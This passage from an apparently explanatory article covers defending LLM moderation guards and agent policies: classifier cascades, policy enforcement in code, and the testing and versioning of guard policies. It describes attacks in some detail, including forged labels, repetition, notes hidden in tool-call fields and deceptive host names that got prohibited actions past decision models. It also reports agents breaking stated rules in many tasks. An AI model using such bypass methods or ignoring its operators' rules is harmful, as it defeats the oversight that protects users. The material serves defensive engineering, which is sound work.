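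The first stage catches 95% of harmful posts, so improving the guard or the moderators could not raise the cascade's overall recall above that. The forum could lower the classifier's threshold. If that raised its recall to 99% and its false-positive rate to 30%, the cascade would catch about seven more harmful posts a day but would also make nearly 2,000 more calls to the guard. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what those seven posts contain.

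The rates for later stages have to be measured on the posts that earlier stages pass on. Those posts are harder to classify than average, so a guard that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary posts may wrongly flag a much larger share of those that an earlier classifier marked as suspicious.

A cascade can also be weaker under attack than its strongest model, because a harmful post gets through if either stage labels it safe. If a forgery or a repeated text got 80% of the posts the fast classifier would otherwise flag past it, the cascade's recall would fall to 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.89 ≈ 0.17, even if the guard behind it were immune. Running both models on every post and acting on either one's flag would avoid this, but it would lose the compute saved by running the guard on only some posts, and it would combine both models' false alarms.

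The forum could take two less expensive precautions. It could use the pattern detector to send every post with label-like text to the guard, whatever the classifier's result, instead of removing the post. A false alarm would then add only one guard call. The forum could also send the guard a random sample of the posts that the classifier cleared, to find harmful posts it missed. In the example, only 10 of the 8,830 cleared posts are harmful, so a daily sample of 500 would find one about every two days, if the guard recognised it. The forum would need a few months of samples to check whether the 95% figure is accurate.

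Doubtful cases are hard to identify because attacks can change a verdict without lowering the model's confidence. Sending even a very large share of messages for review therefore helps only partly. When Azizi and colleagues sent the least confident 46% of attacked messages for review, the decision models still let through 25% of the prohibited ones. Reviewing the same number of messages could have caught all of them if the reviewers had known which ones to check.

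Disagreement between answers to the same question is a better signal. Azizi and colleagues asked each question under two sets of option names and blocked when the answers differed. This usually worked better than making the model stricter, but an attacker who searched for text that fooled both versions raised LAYA-ML's false approvals on one policy from 12.0% to 83.1%. Because gpt-oss-safeguard returns no probability, the forum could rely on a third answer in the policy or compare the guard's verdict with a different model's. Moderators should see the complete post, since a person will easily notice a second forum question pasted under an advertisement.

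The October 2026 guide that Ponak and colleagues announced for ROOST and Musubi treats a cascade as one option among several. Its criteria for a model are accuracy on the developer's own policy, cost at the developer's scale, speed, and how easily the developer can steer the model when the policy changes. It also covers when to pass cases from a small model to a larger one, how to set thresholds, and when a single model is better.

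*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks requests to Uber's customer-facing agents and the agents' replies. The team considered a cascade that settles obvious cases by quickly comparing them with stored examples and sends the rest to an LLM. The cascade classified well, but the team would have had to maintain both an index of examples and a model. They chose a single LLM that reads the policy and answers in one token, with a median delay of 95 milliseconds in their comparison. A first stage saves little time when a policy-reading guard is already that fast.

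Uber's system also rejects prompts over a length limit before they reach the model. This affects 2.1% of real traffic and should stop very long repetition attacks.

### Rules that code can check

Some rules don't need a guard. A payment system can enforce a transfer limit by comparing two numbers, and no wording in the request will change the result.

Azizi and colleagues first tried to protect decision models by giving them only the fields of a tool call that the policy mentions, leaving out the untrusted text. In 16 of 18 cases, this did better than moving the model's threshold to make it equally strict, and in the other two it tied. On one policy, however, it blocked 68.7% of permitted actions. An attacker who knew about the defence could also write inside a remaining field, for example by adding a note after an outside address claiming that the address was an approved mirror of an internal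 one. Averaged over the six policies, this got 20% to 66% of prohibited actions through, depending on the model.

Next, they had a program parse each field and pass on only the value, such as the bare host name. This removed the note, and that attack's success rate fell to zero. But the attacker could still choose a misleading value. For example, the host "api.internal.corp.paste.ee" contains the company's internal name but belongs to paste.ee, an outside site. Values like this fooled the models 20% to 50% of the time on average.

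Finally, they dropped the model and applied each policy to the parsed values in code. The code was right on every item under all six policies and resisted both attacks. A program that can parse the values reliably enough to protect the model can usually make the decision without it. The code did so well partly because the benchmark writes every relevant attribute into the tool call, whereas a toxic message has no field that records whether it is toxic. Code can also contain the models' mistake. For example, a rule that looked for "internal.corp" anywhere in the host name would approve the attacker's site.

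Code should therefore replace the guard when every term in the rule corresponds to a value that software can read exactly, and the attacker can't falsify that value. On the forum, the division might look like this:

| Rule | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Accounts less than a day old may not post links | Code, from the account's age and the parsed links |
| Trades above 50 euros need a moderator's approval | Code, from the price and the moderators' own records |
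| No links to listed cheat sites | Code, from each link's registered domain |
| Do not explain how to use a cheat | Guard |

The second row also deals with false claims of approval. If the software looks up the approval in a record that only moderators can change, what the seller writes makes no difference.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the policies for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Of those, 95% needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The medical-records policy is less informative because the researchers had LLMs write it. In the other two, which came with their benchmarks, code could enforce 59 of 69 requirements, or 86%.

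They then ran agents that had the rules only in their prompts. The agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. On the airline tasks, the rate was 52% with GPT-4o and 20% with the stronger GPT-5. With the checks in place, the rate was necessarily zero, because the same checks counted the violations.

Surprisingly, the checks didn't make the agents less useful. The in-car assistant completed 72% of its tasks with them and 59% without. The airline agents also did slightly better with them, although that difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks help because a refused action returns an error message explaining which rule it broke, so the agent can try something permitted. A guard that returns only "unsafe" gives the agent much less information for choosing another action.

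The remaining rules concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, and terms that take common sense to interpret. For example, an airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks for it. A developer could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but this changes the rule and will frustrate people who ask for their money back in other words. These rules still need a guard, though its policy can now be shorter.

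### Protecting and testing the policy

A written policy strongly influences the decisions of a guard that reads it, so a careless edit can do as much damage as an attack. The policy text, option names and prompt template should all be under the same controls as program code, and no user, web page or tool should be able to change them.

Pal and colleagues show how much the wording matters. They kept the model fixed and varied only what it read about the agent's job.

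| What the guard read | Accuracy | Wrongly approved | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| List of permitted requests and replies | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Same list after one revision | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Revised list and a list of forbidden ones | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

One round of rewriting, based on the guard's mistakes, halved the wrong approvals without increasing the number of wrongly blocked messages. Adding a second list halved the wrong approvals again but more than doubled the number of wrongly blocked messages. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the benchmark's labels come from the same list of permitted requests that the guard reads. The test also covers only users who attack the agent directly, not hostile web pages or tool results.

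Uber changes a policy by editing a copy, never the live version, and tests the copy on three collections: clear cases that must never go wrong, attacks and borderline cases, and samples of real traffic. The tests exclude the examples that prompted the change, their near-duplicates and other messages from the same attack campaign. If the new version meets fixed limits on errors and delay, an independent reviewer must approve it. It then runs in "shadow mode", judging real messages without affecting them, before a limited release. Uber can restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

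Shadow mode shows where the old and new policies disagree, but not which is right. Uber uses a stronger model to judge samples without giving it the guard's verdict. People then check the cases where the two models differ, and some where they agree, since both can make the same mistake.

The system also records the policy version with every decision. If a player appeals against a March removal after the forum changed its rule on warnings in April, the moderators can rerun the post under the March policy and see whether the guard misapplied the rule or the rule was bad. They would also need the model version and the prompt template. When Kanwat retrained the segment-max guard with the same recipe and newer software, its bypass rate was 0.95%, compared with 0.81% in the first run. That difference is harmless, but without a record nobody could tell whether a larger one came from the policy,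 the model or an attacker.

For the forum, the permanent tests should include the edits described earlier, such as deleting the rule on cheats and checking that the advertisement now passes. They should also include forged tasks placed before and after a harmful post, with harmless and harmful decoys and with labels in the languages the forum's players use. Moderators can add every successful attack they find, provided that a person decides what the rule should say. Uber's system can draft policy changes automatically but can't approve them, which prevents attackers from provoking a defence into banning legitimate requests.
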